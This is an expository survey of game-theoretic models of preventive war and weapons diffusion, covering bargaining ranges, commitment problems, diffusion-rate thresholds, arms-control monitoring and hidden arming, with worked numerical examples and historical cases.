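# Formal models of arms diffusion and preventive war

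## Why a state might attack before its rival grows stronger

A preventive war is an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Historians have long treated the motive as common. A.J.P. Taylor, for example, thought that every war between the European great powers from 1848 to 1918 began this way. In the 1990s, political scientists began to model the choice as a game between two states, drawing many of their examples from nuclear weapons. Arms diffusion, the spread of a new weapon from states that have it to states that do not, makes the problem acute because one weapon can, within a few years, change which state would win a war. Writers on AI policy have since applied the same reasoning to advanced AI, which can also leak or be stolen.

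In what follows, state A fears losing ground and may attack, and state B may acquire the weapon.

### The bargaining range

War is harder to explain than it looks because it destroys things both sides value. Whatever division of the stakes a war would produce, the two states could agree to it beforehand and avoid the losses from fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made this the central puzzle, arguing that an account of why a state wants to fight is incomplete until it also explains why the two sides could not find a deal that both preferred to war.

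Suppose the states dispute something worth 1, such as a territory, and let x be A's share. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. War costs A cA and B cB, in the same units as the stake. Fighting is then worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. A prefers any x above p − cA to war, and B prefers any x below p + cB. The values of x between these two limits form the bargaining range.

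If A wins with probability 0.8 and each side's cost of fighting is 0.05, war is worth 0.75 to A and 0.15 to B. Both sides therefore prefer any settlement that gives A a share between 0.75 and 0.85 to war. The width of this range, 0.10, is the sum of the two costs, so it stays the same if A becomes weaker, but the range shifts down. At even odds, it runs from 0.45 to 0.55. Each side's share in peace roughly tracks what it could get by fighting, so a state that loses military strength gets a worse settlement even without a war.

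Fearon's result assumes, among other things, that the stake can be divided, but a throne or a holy site may be hard to divide. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that even then the states have a better option than war. They could draw lots, with A's chance set at 0.8, which would give each state the same odds as fighting, without the destruction. But the loser of the draw might refuse to hand over the prize.

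### Why the states may miss the deal

One standard explanation is private information. Each state knows more about its own forces and resolve than its rival does, and each has a reason to exaggerate them to get a better bargain. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese war of 1904. Japan had good intelligence on Russian weaknesses in the region and a better idea than the Russians of how well its own army would fight. Russian leaders, confident of their strength, refused to compromise. They had no reason to believe Japan if it said its army was better than they supposed, and Japan could not explain its war plan without ruining it.

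The second explanation is the commitment problem, which can lead to war even when neither side has secrets. No court or police force enforces agreements between states. If B will have an incentive to break a promise once it is stronger, A has good reason to disregard that promise now.

Preventive war is one form of this, and preemptive war is another. A preemptive attack answers an assault that the attacker believes to be imminent, and is motivated by the advantage of striking first. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but who would each shoot the other in the back given the chance. Suppose, in the earlier example, that A wins with probability 0.87 if it strikes first but only 0.76 if B does. A will refrain from attacking only if its share is at least 0.82, and B only if A's share is at most 0.81, so no division satisfies both. Fearon doubted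 that this extreme case explains many wars, because the powers of 1914 had lived in peace with the same military technology before that July. A preventive attacker need not expect an assault; it is concerned about the bargain it will have to live with in later years.

### A shift that both sides see coming

To see when that concern is enough to cause war, suppose the states divide a new stake worth 1 in every period, forever. Each state values a payoff in the next period δ times as much as the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1, so receiving 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total. A would win a war today with probability p. B will have the weapon from the next period on, which permanently lowers A's chance of winning to p′. Both states know all of this.

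If A attacks now, the winner keeps the whole flow of benefits. Fearon counts the cost of war once, while Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, treat it as lasting destruction and count it in every period from the war onward. Under Bas and Coe's assumption, war today is worth (p − cA)/(1 − δ) to A, where p is A's probability of winning, cA is its cost of war per period, and δ is the discount factor.

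If A waits, it faces a stronger B. From then on B can secure 1 − p′ − cB per period by fighting, so it will not honour any arrangement that leaves it with less. The most A can count on is therefore p′ + cB in each later period, which is worth δ(p′ + cB)/(1 − δ) today. B can improve the offer by giving way in the present, while it is still weak, but it cannot hand over more than the whole of the current stake, which is 1. A attacks even after that total concession if

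(p − cA)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ(p′ + cB)/(1 − δ).

Suppose A's chance of winning a war now, p, is 0.8, and B will have a weapon next period that cuts it to 0.5. The prize is worth 1 per period, war costs each side 0.05 per period, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. War now is worth (0.8 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.9) = 7.5 to A. Peace is worth at most 1 + 4.95 = 5.95, because B can concede no more than the whole prize this period and will concede at most 0.55 per period once it has the weapon. A therefore attacks.

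Both states would do better than they would by fighting if A received 0.8 of the stake in every period. A's total would be 8 instead of 7.5, and B's would be 2 instead of 1.5. But B cannot commit in advance to keeping these terms, because once it has the weapon, keeping them is still worth 2 to it, while fighting is worth 4.5.

The inequality is hard to satisfy because A gets the best terms that B would accept after the shift. In Fearon's version, the rising state makes the demands and leaves the declining state with only its war value, so p′ − cA replaces p′ + cB. A much smaller shift is then enough to make A attack. The table shows the smallest fall in A's chance of winning that makes A attack, starting from 0.8 and with both costs at 0.05.

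| Discount factor δ | A gets the best later terms | B gets the best later terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.003 |

Patience makes preventive war more likely, although it helps cooperation in many repeated games. If A does not attack, it gets one good period followed by a permanent loss, and the more it cares about the future, the less that one period can make up for the loss.

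More information would not remove A's reason to attack, because A and B already agree on the odds of winning before and after the shift, on the costs of war, and on each other's motives. B need not be aggressive, and A need not suspect it of planning an attack. In Fearon's words, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept". Like B, A has a commitment problem. It cannot bind itself to fight later rather than accept a smaller share, because both states know that giving way will then be better for A than fighting. If it could, B's new weapon would give B no bargaining leverage, and A would have no reason to attack now.

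Germany in 1914 is the usual example. Its leaders feared the growth of Russian power, and Austria feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have gained by promising restraint there, but Fearon thinks the promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. A stronger Russia would have been tempted to push harder, whatever it intended in 1914. He does not claim that the preventive motive alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and on his reading the motive made them more willing to risk war.

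A rising state can sometimes avoid a preventive attack by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A power that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, which weakened their reason to attack. Anything that lets the rising state hand over more today also helps, and Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, mentions borrowing and foreign aid. But if the thing conceded is itself a source of military power, the concession brings about the shift that the weaker side fears. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, in large part because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more.

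### Sudden shifts and slow ones

How large must a shift be? Powell had modelled power transitions between states in 1999, and Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, turned the answer into a general rule, which the 2006 article then applied to war. Write M_A and M_B for what each state can secure by fighting at a given date. Bargaining must fail if

δM_B(next period) − M_B(now) > total value of the stakes − [M_A(now) + M_B(now)].

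The left side measures how much B's strength grows within one period. The right side is the surplus from peace, which is what remains of the stakes after each state receives its war value. If the shift happens only once, this inequality is a rearrangement of the earlier one. If the states are also very patient, it simplifies to p − p′ > cA + cB, which means the fall in A's chance of winning must exceed the width of the bargaining range. Powell measures the cost of war as the fraction of the stakes it destroys and gets nearly the same threshold. If war destroys a tenth of the stakes, a patient A attacks when waiting would lower its chance of winning by more than about 0.11.

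The rule also applies beyond preventive war. Powell shows that it covers preemption, since a state that declines to strike first gives that advantage to its rival and so shifts power toward it. The rule also covers coups and long civil wars, at least in the models that Powell surveys. He concedes that a shift bigger than the entire surplus "may seem substantively suspect", because a state that sees its power declining can usually recover some of the loss by spending more on arms. This objection is serious for an ordinary change in the military balance but weaker for a weapon like the atomic bomb, where, as Bas and Coe argue, no affordable amount of extra conventional arming would restore the old odds. The surplus can also be small, so even a modest shift may exceed it when A expects small losses from war.

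A loss of power that causes war when it happens within one period can leave room for a settlement when it is spread over several. If δ stays at 0.9 and A's chance of winning again falls from 0.8 to 0.5, but in six steps of 0.05, no single step comes near the threshold. B can then make concessions in every period of its rise instead of only one, and the best peace A can count on is worth 7.6, just above the 7.5 it expects from war.

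The margin in that example is thin, however, and depends on how much A values the future. If δ rises to 0.95, every step of the decline still falls short of the one-period threshold, but war now is worth 15 to A, while peace is worth only 13.4 even if B concedes the entire stake in all six periods of its rise. A's losses at the end of the decline outweigh everything B can concede during it. Testing each period separately can therefore fail to detect a war that the decline as a whole makes certain.

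Krainin (2015) derived a condition under which slow but persistent changes in power cause preventive war. He also found that the war may come only after a delay. If the steep part of A's decline is some years off, A can collect B's concessions in the meantime and attack when the drop is close. Krainin connects the result to power transition theory, an older school that links major wars to long-term changes in relative power. The result is consistent with Powell's inequality, which gives a condition under which war must happen but does not settle what happens when a shift is too small to meet it. Slow shifts give the two states more chances to strike a bargain, but whether those chances are enough to prevent war depends on how far A will decline and how much A cares about its eventual position.

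Sudden shifts in power are probably more relevant to weapons than gradual ones. In *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Kocher contrasts Iran with Japan and West Germany in the 1980s. The Japanese and West German economies grew fast relative to the American economy, but the United States never treated either country as a security threat. Iran was, if anything, falling behind economically, but it could transform its position by building a nuclear bomb.

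Powell describes another motive, which does not require a shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state may come to prefer fighting one war to paying for deterrence forever. President Eisenhower raised this concern in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government".

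The calculations above all assume that A knows B will get the weapon, and when. Real weapons programmes stall, fail or succeed early, and B may hide its programme, so A usually has to decide whether to attack based on how likely a shift in power is.

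## How the speed of diffusion decides between peace and attack

Bas and Coe centre their model on the likelihood that a weapon will spread. In every period, there is a known probability that the weapon reaches a state that does not yet have it, so both states know the odds of a shift in power but not its date. Suppose B's weapon would cut A's chance of winning a war from 0.8 to 0.5. A may well attack if the weapon is certain to arrive next period and do nothing if the chance is one in fifty, although the loss would be the same in either case. The model gives a formula for the probability at which A switches from peace to attack.

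### The model

As before, the two states divide a stake worth 1 in every period, and a war settles the division permanently. The states take turns proposing a new division. When one proposes, the other can accept the proposal, reject it and keep the existing division, or go to war. After a peaceful period, either state may obtain the weapon by chance before the next period begins.

A's chance of winning depends on who has the weapon. The two digits in each symbol stand for A and B, with 1 for a state that has the weapon and 0 for one that does not.

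| Symbol | Who has the weapon | A's chance of winning in the examples below |
|---|---|---|
| p00 | Neither | 0.5 |
| p10 | Only A | 0.8 |
| p01 | Only B | 0.2 |
| p11 | Both | 0.5 |

A state always does better in war when it alone has the weapon than when both states or neither have it. But A's prospects in war when neither state has the weapon (p00) can differ from its prospects when both do (p11). For instance, if A has the larger army, that advantage may matter less once both states have nuclear weapons.

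While neither state has the weapon, A obtains it in a given period with probability λA and B with probability λB. Once A has it, B's chance becomes λ. If B gets it first, A's chance becomes λBA. Bas and Coe assume that a state's chance never falls when its rival succeeds first. They argue that it may rise because the state that is behind now knows the weapon is feasible, which can guide its efforts, and because it can steal its rival's technology through espionage.

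Once both states have the weapon, no further shift is coming and they do not fight. If A's share lies between p11 − cA and p11 + cB, it stays there; otherwise it moves at once to the nearer limit. (The article's first proposition gives the lower limit as p10 − cA, but the proof in the appendix has p11 − cA.) With costs of 0.05 each, if A had been taking nearly the whole stake, its share would fall to 0.55.

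### The risk at which A attacks

Suppose A alone has the weapon. War now is worth (p10 − cA)/(1 − δ) to A. The best peace B can offer is the whole stake in every period until B obtains the weapon, after which A's share drops to p11 + cB. Call the value of this peace V. Then

V = 1 + δ[λ(p11 + cB)/(1 − δ) + (1 − λ)V].

V appears on both sides because, if B does not get the weapon this period, A faces the same situation in the next one. Solving for V gives

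V = [1 + δλ(p11 + cB)/(1 − δ)] / [1 − δ(1 − λ)].

A attacks if war is worth more than V. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ(1 − λ), and moving the cost terms that λ multiplies to the right, turns this into the condition in the article:

p10 − cA + [δ/(1 − δ)]λ(p10 − p11) > 1 + [δ/(1 − δ)]λ(cA + cB).

When λ = 1, this is the earlier condition for a shift certain to happen next period. If the inequality fails, the states can always find a settlement. A's value from peace rises smoothly with its share. It is below A's war value when A gets nothing and at least equal to it when A gets everything, so some share makes A indifferent between peace and war. B then receives the rest, including what both sides save by not fighting, and is better off than in a war.

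Solving the condition for λ gives the threshold above which A attacks:

λ* = (1 − δ)(1 − p10 + cA) / [δ(p10 − p11 − cA − cB)].

The formula can be read as A's decision whether to wait one more period before attacking. Suppose war costs each side 0.05 and δ = 0.95. War is worth 0.75 per period to A, so A gains 0.25 by waiting a period if B hands over the whole stake. If B obtains the weapon during that period, A will receive 0.55 instead of 0.75 in every later period, a loss with a present value of 3.8. The gain from waiting equals the expected loss when λ × 3.8 = 0.25, so λ* is about 6.6%. If a period is a year, a rival at the threshold would take about 15 years on average to get the weapon, and A would attack any rival with a shorter average time.

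The threshold is very sensitive to the cost of war and to how much the states value the future, as the table shows for the same shift from 0.8 to 0.5.

| Cost of war to each side | δ = 0.90 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13.9% | 6.6% | 1.3% |
| 0.10 | 33.3% | 15.8% | 3.0% |
| 0.12 | 59.3% | 28.1% | 5.4% |

Higher costs raise the threshold because they make fighting less valuable to A, which increases what it gains from another peaceful period, and because they reduce what A loses if B succeeds. The second effect dominates as the total cost of war approaches the size of the shift. A never attacks if total costs reach 0.3, which is the size of the shift. With δ = 0.95, A stops attacking slightly earlier. Once the cost to each side exceeds about 0.14 (0.28 in total), λ* is above 1, so A would not attack even if B were certain to have the weapon next period.

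Below the threshold the states settle, but B pays more for peace as its chances improve. The smallest share that keeps A from attacking is

p10 − cA + [δ/(1 − δ)]λ(p10 − p11 − cA − cB),

which is 0.75 + 3.8λ with costs of 0.05 and δ = 0.95. Every extra percentage point of risk costs B another 0.038 of the stake for as long as it lacks the weapon. A attacks when this share would have to exceed 1.

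In the models of Fearon and Powell, a preventive war forestalls a shift in power that both sides expect. In Bas and Coe's model, A decides whether to attack based on the probability that B will get the weapon, so wars and shifts in power need not go together. If that probability is 7% per period, A attacks, although without an attack B would still lack the weapon after ten periods in about 48% of cases. If it is 5%, A waits, and B gets the weapon within ten periods in about 40% of cases. Anyone who checked only whether wars came just before actual shifts in power would therefore find a weak connection, even if every state had behaved exactly as the model predicts.

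Bas and Coe's example of a high diffusion rate is the Musket Wars in early nineteenth-century New Zealand, in which Maori tribes with firearms attacked tribes likely to get them soon.

### A risk that grows over time

A constant rate suits a weapon acquired through trade, which could arrive at any time. But each year's work, help from abroad or stolen design brings a nuclear programme closer to a bomb, so Bas and Coe also let λ rise for a number of periods before it levels off. They prove that if the shift in power is larger than the total cost of war, fighting becomes steadily more attractive to A, relative to peace, until λ stops rising.

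The same threshold applies in each period. If the current risk is below λ*, A does better to accept B's concessions for another period, since it can attack in the next one if B has not succeeded. If the risk is above λ*, A does better to attack now, and this will not change later because the risk does not fall.

In the next table, the risk rises by one percentage point per period. Costs are 0.05 each and δ is 0.95, so the threshold is 6.6%.

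| Period | Risk that B gets the weapon | Share A needs to keep the peace | Chance that B has the weapon by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.79 | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.83 | 3% |
| 3 | 3% | 0.86 | 6% |
| 4 | 4% | 0.90 | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.94 | 14% |
| 6 | 6% | 0.98 | 19% |
| 7 | 7% | more than 1 | A attacks first |

B obtains the weapon before any attack about 19% of the time. This happens by chance and not because A miscalculated, since the risk A took was worth taking in every period.

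A slower programme is more likely to escape attack. If the risk rises by half a percentage point per period, it stays below the threshold for 13 periods, and B succeeds before A attacks about 37% of the time. A higher cost of war has an even stronger effect. With costs of 0.12 for each side, the threshold is 28%. If the risk again rises by one point per period, A waits for 28 periods before attacking, and by then B has the weapon in about 99% of cases.

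This makes it hard to tell why a state did not attack while its rival armed. The state may have thought war was not worth fighting at any level of risk, or it may have meant to attack later and waited too long. Bas and Coe think the second explanation may be part of why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before its first nuclear test in 1949, which came years earlier than American intelligence expected. They concede that they cannot tell from the model which explanation is right.

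### Why B gains by hiding its progress

If A decides when to attack based on the risk it perceives, B has a reason to control what A can see. Bas and Coe compare two extremes. In one, A can follow every step of B's programme. A has built the weapon itself, so it knows which steps remain and can wait to attack until B is about to succeed. If the shift in power is big enough to justify a war, B suffers the war and never gets the weapon.

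At the other extreme, A sees nothing until the weapon appears. It has to estimate B's progress from its own experience and what it knows about B's technical ability. A difficult weapon can involve many mistakes and delays, so the estimate covers many possible dates and the risk that B gets the weapon in any one period stays low.

Suppose A knows only that B will succeed within the next 20 periods, with each period equally likely. The risk is 1 in 20 in the first period, 1 in 19 in the second if B has not yet succeeded, and so on. With the threshold at 6.6%, A attacks in the sixth period if B has not succeeded by then, so B has a 25% chance of getting the weapon first. If the range is 40 periods instead, A waits for 25 of them and B's chance rises to 62.5%. If A could watch the programme closely, B would not succeed in either case.

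Secrecy is also dangerous for B. In the 20-period example, A attacks in the sixth period even if B is still more than a dozen periods from success. A would have held off if it had known this, so B may want to show that its progress is slow. A ignores B's claims of slow progress because B would say the same if it were close to success, but A can check what inspections reveal.

Bas and Coe conclude that a state with a slow programme may eventually have to admit inspectors to avoid an attack, while a state with a fast one should delay or refuse. Presumably A would then treat a refusal as a sign of fast progress. That would limit how much B could gain from secrecy, unless B had some other reason to keep inspectors out.

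All of this concerns B's progress, because A already knows that B is trying to get the weapon. In earlier models, B had only one attempt at the weapon, so once A knew about the attempt, B had no progress left to hide.

### Before either state has the weapon

War looks most likely when one state has a new weapon and the other does not. But a state that expects its rival to get there first may prefer to fight before anyone has the weapon. To see when, Bas and Coe define the expected shift in A's chance of winning over the next period:

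Δp = λA(1 − λB)(p10 − p00) + (1 − λA)λB(p01 − p00) + λAλB(p11 − p00).

The three terms cover the cases in which only A, only B or both obtain the weapon. A negative Δp means that A should expect to lose ground. When Δp is zero or negative, A attacks if

p00 − cA − [δ/(1 − δ)]Δp > 1 + δS.

If A waits and the balance of power then changes, S is how much more A can expect to get than by fighting at that point. S is zero if the change leads to war. At most, S equals everything the two sides save by staying at peace, which is (cA + cB)/(1 − δ), or 2 with costs of 0.05 each and δ = 0.95.

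Now let B be much closer to the weapon, with λB = 0.2 and λA = 0.02. The chances of winning are those in the first table, so Δp = 0.0048 − 0.0588 = −0.054. Let λBA be 0.1, which is above the 6.6% threshold. That threshold applies to B too because the example is symmetric, so B would attack A if it alone had the weapon. A would also attack B if it got the weapon first, since λ is at least as high as λB. A therefore gets a surplus only if both states obtain the weapon in the same period, which has a probability of 0.004, so S is 0.008. The left side of the condition is 0.45 + 19 × 0.054, or about 1.48, and the right side is about 1.01, so A attacks at once. War at even odds is worth 9 to A, while the best possible peace is worth about 7.2.

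If both rates are 0.2 instead, A is as likely to gain the advantage as to lose it, so Δp is zero. The left side falls to 0.45, and neither state attacks. But this peace probably will not last. In each period there is a 32% chance that exactly one state obtains the weapon and then attacks, and only a 4% chance that both obtain it together, which would make the peace permanent. The probability that the states eventually go to war is therefore 8/9.

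Scholars of preventive war, such as Jack Levy, had long described how a state may fight now because it expects to have to fight later on worse terms. The surplus term captures this motive. It does not arise in Fearon's and Powell's models, where power always shifts toward the same state, and that state has no reason to start a war while its position is improving. When a weapon spreads, however, B may gain an advantage and then fear losing it as A catches up.

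Suppose the example is changed so that λB is 0.15, while λA stays at 0.02. If λBA is 0.1, B would attack once it had the weapon, so A attacks now. If λBA is only 0.02, B would feel safe enough to settle. A would then get 0.25 of the stake per period, compared with the 0.15 it could expect from war at that stage, so A waits. A better chance of catching up later therefore makes A more likely to attack now, because it would lead B to attack once B had the weapon.

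A state may also attack when it expects no war after the weapon spreads. Bas and Coe list parameter values that produce every combination of war and peace across three situations: neither state has the weapon, only A has it, or only B has it. In one combination, the states fight while neither has the weapon but would settle once either had it. A starts with a 60% chance of winning, which would drop to 10% if B got the weapon. In each period, B has a 25% chance of getting it and A has a 1% chance. A attacks at the start because it would have to accept a very poor settlement from an armed B. Bas and Coe use this result to explain why Egypt had reason to attack Israel's nuclear programme before the 1967 war, when neither country had a deliverable nuclear weapon.

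### When the states cannot foresee the next weapon

In these examples both states know what the weapon will do. That is plausible if they have seen it used elsewhere, as Egypt and Israel had with nuclear weapons. Before a weapon exists anywhere, states have only a vague idea of what may be invented, and most new military technologies change the balance of power very little. The average Δp across all possible inventions is close to zero. The condition for attack then fails, because p00 − cA is always less than 1.

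A war before either rival has the weapon is therefore more likely when the weapon is spreading to new regions than when someone is about to invent it. Bas and Coe expect more such wars when states can see a powerful weapon coming, as during the spread of European firearms or nuclear weapons, than when rivals have similar arms and nobody knows what the next important weapon will be.

*Peaceful Uncertainty* (Bas and Schub 2017) reaches a related conclusion about power in general. In its model, states do not know how the balance of power will change and have to estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than in models where states foresee each shift, and a sudden advantage is less dangerous than those models imply. Statistical tests on power shifts and wars between states support the model.

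States may still attack, however, when the future balance is uncertain. In an appendix, Bas and Coe let new technologies keep arriving, each of which resets A's chance of winning to a random value. The states cannot predict the next value, but they know the average. A state with an unusually favourable balance therefore expects to lose its advantage, and it attacks if the advantage is large enough. The equations have no simple solution, so Bas and Coe solved them by computer for many combinations of costs, discount factors and rates of change. The more often the balance changed, the narrower the range of balances at which both states kept the peace. This result probably differs from Bas and Schub's because a state that knows its advantage is abnormal has a reason to use it quickly, while one that has to estimate where the balance is heading is less sure that its advantage will disappear.

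### Limited attacks, inspections and the choice to arm

The threshold λ* depends on the assumption that a state that wins a war never faces a threat from its rival again. This makes attacking more valuable than it would be if the loser could rebuild. With costs of 0.05 each and δ = 0.95, if doubts about how long a victory would last reduced A's value for war from 0.75 to 0.70 per period, the threshold would rise from 6.6% to 10.5%.

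For simplicity, Bas and Coe also give A no option short of full war, such as bombing a laboratory or sabotaging a plant. They argue that a state would launch such limited attacks for the same reasons as a full war, and would choose whichever was more cost-effective.

But in *Hassling*, Schram (2021) modelled low-level operations that weaken a rising state and found that they can avert a full preventive war and leave both states better off. His cases include Israel's 2007 air strike on a Syrian reactor (Operation Outside the Box) and American operations against Iraq between 1991 and 2003.

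Bas and Coe's formula shows how this could work. At a risk of 10% per period, A would need a share of 1.13 to keep the peace, which is more than B can give. If strikes cut the risk to 5%, A would need only 0.94. A could then spend up to 0.06 per period on strikes and still prefer this to war, as would B if the strikes did not do much damage. But being better at such low-level attacks can also make outcomes worse. In *When Deterrence Fails*, Schram found that this can happen when a rising state does not know how good its rival is at them, and so does not know how fast it can rise without provoking a response.

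The model also excludes transfers of territory or other resources that would make A permanently stronger. Bas and Coe argue that these would not solve the problem. A would start out stronger but would still expect to lose power relative to B when B got the weapon, so it would demand more. If the weapon mattered enough to cause a war, the necessary transfers would soon threaten B's survival.

Arms control is a more serious omission. Both states could gain if B agreed to give up the weapon in return for a better share. Bas and Coe assume that no such agreement is enforceable, because neither side can monitor the other well enough to catch cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) challenged that premise. B partly controls how well A can see B's programme, because B can let inspectors in.

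In their model, B can pay for a weapons programme that succeeds with probability λ in each period. If B cheats on an agreement and has not yet succeeded, A detects it with probability τ. Cheating does not pay if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V).

S is the value the agreement saves by preventing war or an arms race, and k is what the programme costs B in each period. W is the value of B's position if the programme succeeds, and V is what B gets if A catches it cheating and ends the agreement. The left side is the most B can lose by being caught, and the right side is its expected gain from cheating.

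Suppose the programme costs almost nothing and A would attack if there were no agreement. With war costs of 0.05 each and δ = 0.95, S is 2, W is 9 and V is 3. A then has to detect cheating with a probability of at least 22% per period if λ is 10%, and at least 50% if λ is 20%. Faster diffusion therefore makes war more likely, both because it can push λ above the threshold for attack and because an agreement that would prevent the attack requires better monitoring.

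Coe and Vaynman find that the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting the weapon was, if inspections revealed only whether B was cheating. But inspectors may also learn where B's forces are, how weak they are and how to attack them. B may therefore refuse inspections thorough enough to reassure A, even if it does not intend to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this problem in disputes over Iraq's weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, in arms negotiations between the two world wars, and in the Cold War. Between the wars, for example, the great powers limited large warships, which they could count through espionage, but not armies or air forces, which they would have had to inspect. Bas and Coe's assumption is therefore reasonable when inspections would expose a state to attack, but too pessimistic otherwise.

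In later work on nonproliferation deals, Bas and Coe dropped the assumption that arms control is impossible. They found that states are most likely to reach a deal when a nuclear programme is rudimentary or when it seems close to success. A late deal has to be more generous to B, so if B expects one, it will refuse an early deal and carry on with its programme.

Nobody in the 2012 model decides whether to build the weapon. Bas and Coe defend this on the grounds that some weapons are so valuable relative to their price that any state that could get them would try. But a state would also have to weigh the danger of being attacked. If B could set the pace of its programme and prove it to A, it could keep its chance of getting the weapon at 6.5% per period, just below the 6.6% threshold above which A would attack. B would have to concede nearly the whole stake in the meantime, but it would have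 about an even chance of getting the weapon within ten periods and would never face an attack. B might also decide not to start a programme. Bas and Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016) lets B choose whether to invest in a programme that A observes imperfectly.

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) centres on the decision to arm. It points out that most large and rapid shifts in power result from military investments, which states choose to make. If A can observe B's decision perfectly, its threat of preventive war deters B, and there is no war. If B can hope to arm undetected, it may try, and A may attack without conclusive evidence that B is arming.

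## When the decision to arm is hidden

A weapons programme costs money for years before it changes who would win a war. Debs and Monteiro built their model around this delay. Kocher explains that it gives a stronger state time to strike before the weapon is ready.

### When A can see everything

The basic game has two periods. In the first, B decides whether to pay k for a programme that will give it the weapon in the second. If B is arming, A finds clear evidence of this with probability ps. If B is not arming, A finds nothing. A then either attacks or offers B a share of the stake. An attack ends the programme, and B gets no other chance to arm.

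A makes all the offers, so in peace B gets only what it could get by fighting. Let Δ be the amount by which the weapon raises B's share, and let c be the total loss from a war, all of which falls in the period of fighting. If the weapon would lower A's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.5 and each side would lose 0.05 in a war, then Δ is 0.3 and c is 0.1. Let δ be 0.95 and k be 0.05.

Suppose A knows that B is arming. Attacking lowers A's payoff by 0.1 now, because in peace A keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. But it also prevents a loss of δΔ = 0.285 in the next period, so A attacks. If A is certain to discover a programme, B would spend 0.05 on arming and be attacked before it got the weapon, so B does not arm and A has no reason to attack. In Fearon's model, a shift of this size can make war certain because B grows stronger whatever it does, but here B can avoid war by not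 arming.

When arming is visible, other values of k and c also lead to peace, but for different reasons. If k is greater than δΔ, the weapon is not worth its price, so B would not build it even unopposed. If c is greater than δΔ, A would rather live with an armed B than fight, so B arms openly and A gives B a larger share.

The last case matters for Kocher's argument that the model should ease fears of an American preventive war against China. He thinks the most worrying shift still open to China is a navy that can project power globally, and that the United States could easily see China building one over several decades and deter it. But in the model, the United States can deter the shift only if preventing it is worth a war, which is doubtful when China already has nuclear weapons. If it isn't worth a war, the model would still predict peace, but China might build the navy.

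### When A may miss the programme

Now suppose A may overlook a programme. If A attacked only when it had evidence, B could arm and escape detection with probability 1 − ps. This would not be worth the cost if

(1 − ps)δΔ ≤ k.

With these figures, ps must be at least 0.825. Above that level B does not arm and there is no war, even though A would miss up to about one programme in six.

Below 0.825, neither side can settle on a predictable course. If B always armed, A would always attack, so B would do better not to arm. If B never armed, A would wait for evidence, so B would do better to arm. In equilibrium, each side randomizes, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

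Let q be the probability that B arms. If A sees nothing, it should still put the probability that B is arming at

q(1 − ps)/(1 − q × ps).

A is indifferent between attacking and holding back when this belief, multiplied by δΔ, equals c. In the example, that happens at a belief of 0.1/0.285, or about 35%. Solving for q gives

q = 1/[ps + (1 − ps)δΔ/c].

B's indifference determines how often A holds back. Let r be the probability that A does not attack after seeing nothing. Arming gives B the weapon only if A misses the programme and also holds back, so B is indifferent when r(1 − ps)δΔ = k, or

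r = k/[(1 − ps)δΔ].

If A detects half of all programmes, B arms in 52 of every 100 encounters. A discovers 26 of these programmes and attacks each time. In the other 74 encounters A sees nothing. It holds back in 35% of these and attacks in the remaining 48. B was secretly arming in 17 of those 48 and was doing nothing in 31. There are 74 wars in all, and 31 of them, or 42%, are mistaken.

The table gives the results for other levels of detection.

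| Chance that A detects a programme (ps) | B arms | War | Share of wars that are mistaken | B gets the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 82% | 65% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 74% | 42% | 9% |
| 0.8 | 73% | 64% | 5% | 13% |
| 0.825 or more | never | none | none | never |

Debs and Monteiro prove more generally that better detection makes war possible in fewer cases and, where war remains possible, makes it less likely and less often mistaken. They call a war "mistaken" if B was not arming, and reject the word "accidental" because A attacks deliberately. A also knows that it may be wrong. In the example, whenever A attacks without evidence, it thinks there is a 65% chance that B is not arming.

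Better detection also makes B more likely to arm, until ps reaches the threshold. When A's intelligence is good, finding nothing is stronger evidence that B has not armed, so A would stop attacking without evidence if B armed as rarely as before. B can therefore arm more often, and its chance of getting the weapon doubles between the first and third rows of the table.

A gains nothing from any of this improvement. It is indifferent between attacking and holding back when it sees nothing, so its expected payoff is what it would get by attacking at once, whatever the value of ps. B does no better on average than if it had never been able to arm. The two sides together waste 0.1 in each of the first three rows. At ps = 0.5, about 0.074 of this is the expected cost of war and 0.026 the expected cost of the programme. At 0.8 the figures are 0.064 and 0.036. The probability of war is still about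 62% just below the threshold and zero just above it. In this model, A benefits from better intelligence only if it becomes good enough to deter B altogether.

### Cheaper and more effective attacks

Halving the cost of war in the example, from 0.1 to 0.05, slightly lowers the probability of war at ps = 0.5, from 74% to 70%, but raises the share of wars that are mistaken from 42% to 65%. A is now willing to attack on a weaker suspicion, so B arms only 30% of the time. When A sees nothing, it holds back as often as before, because that frequency depends on what B stands to gain and on the price of the programme. A therefore attacks on suspicion about as often as before, and more of these attacks hit a state that is not arming.

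Debs and Monteiro find the same effect when an attack sets B back for longer. To show this, they had to drop the basic game's most restrictive assumption, that B has a single chance to arm. In their longer version, the game goes on forever and B can decide in every period whether to start a programme. An attack removes this option for N periods. If B gets the weapon, it keeps it permanently.

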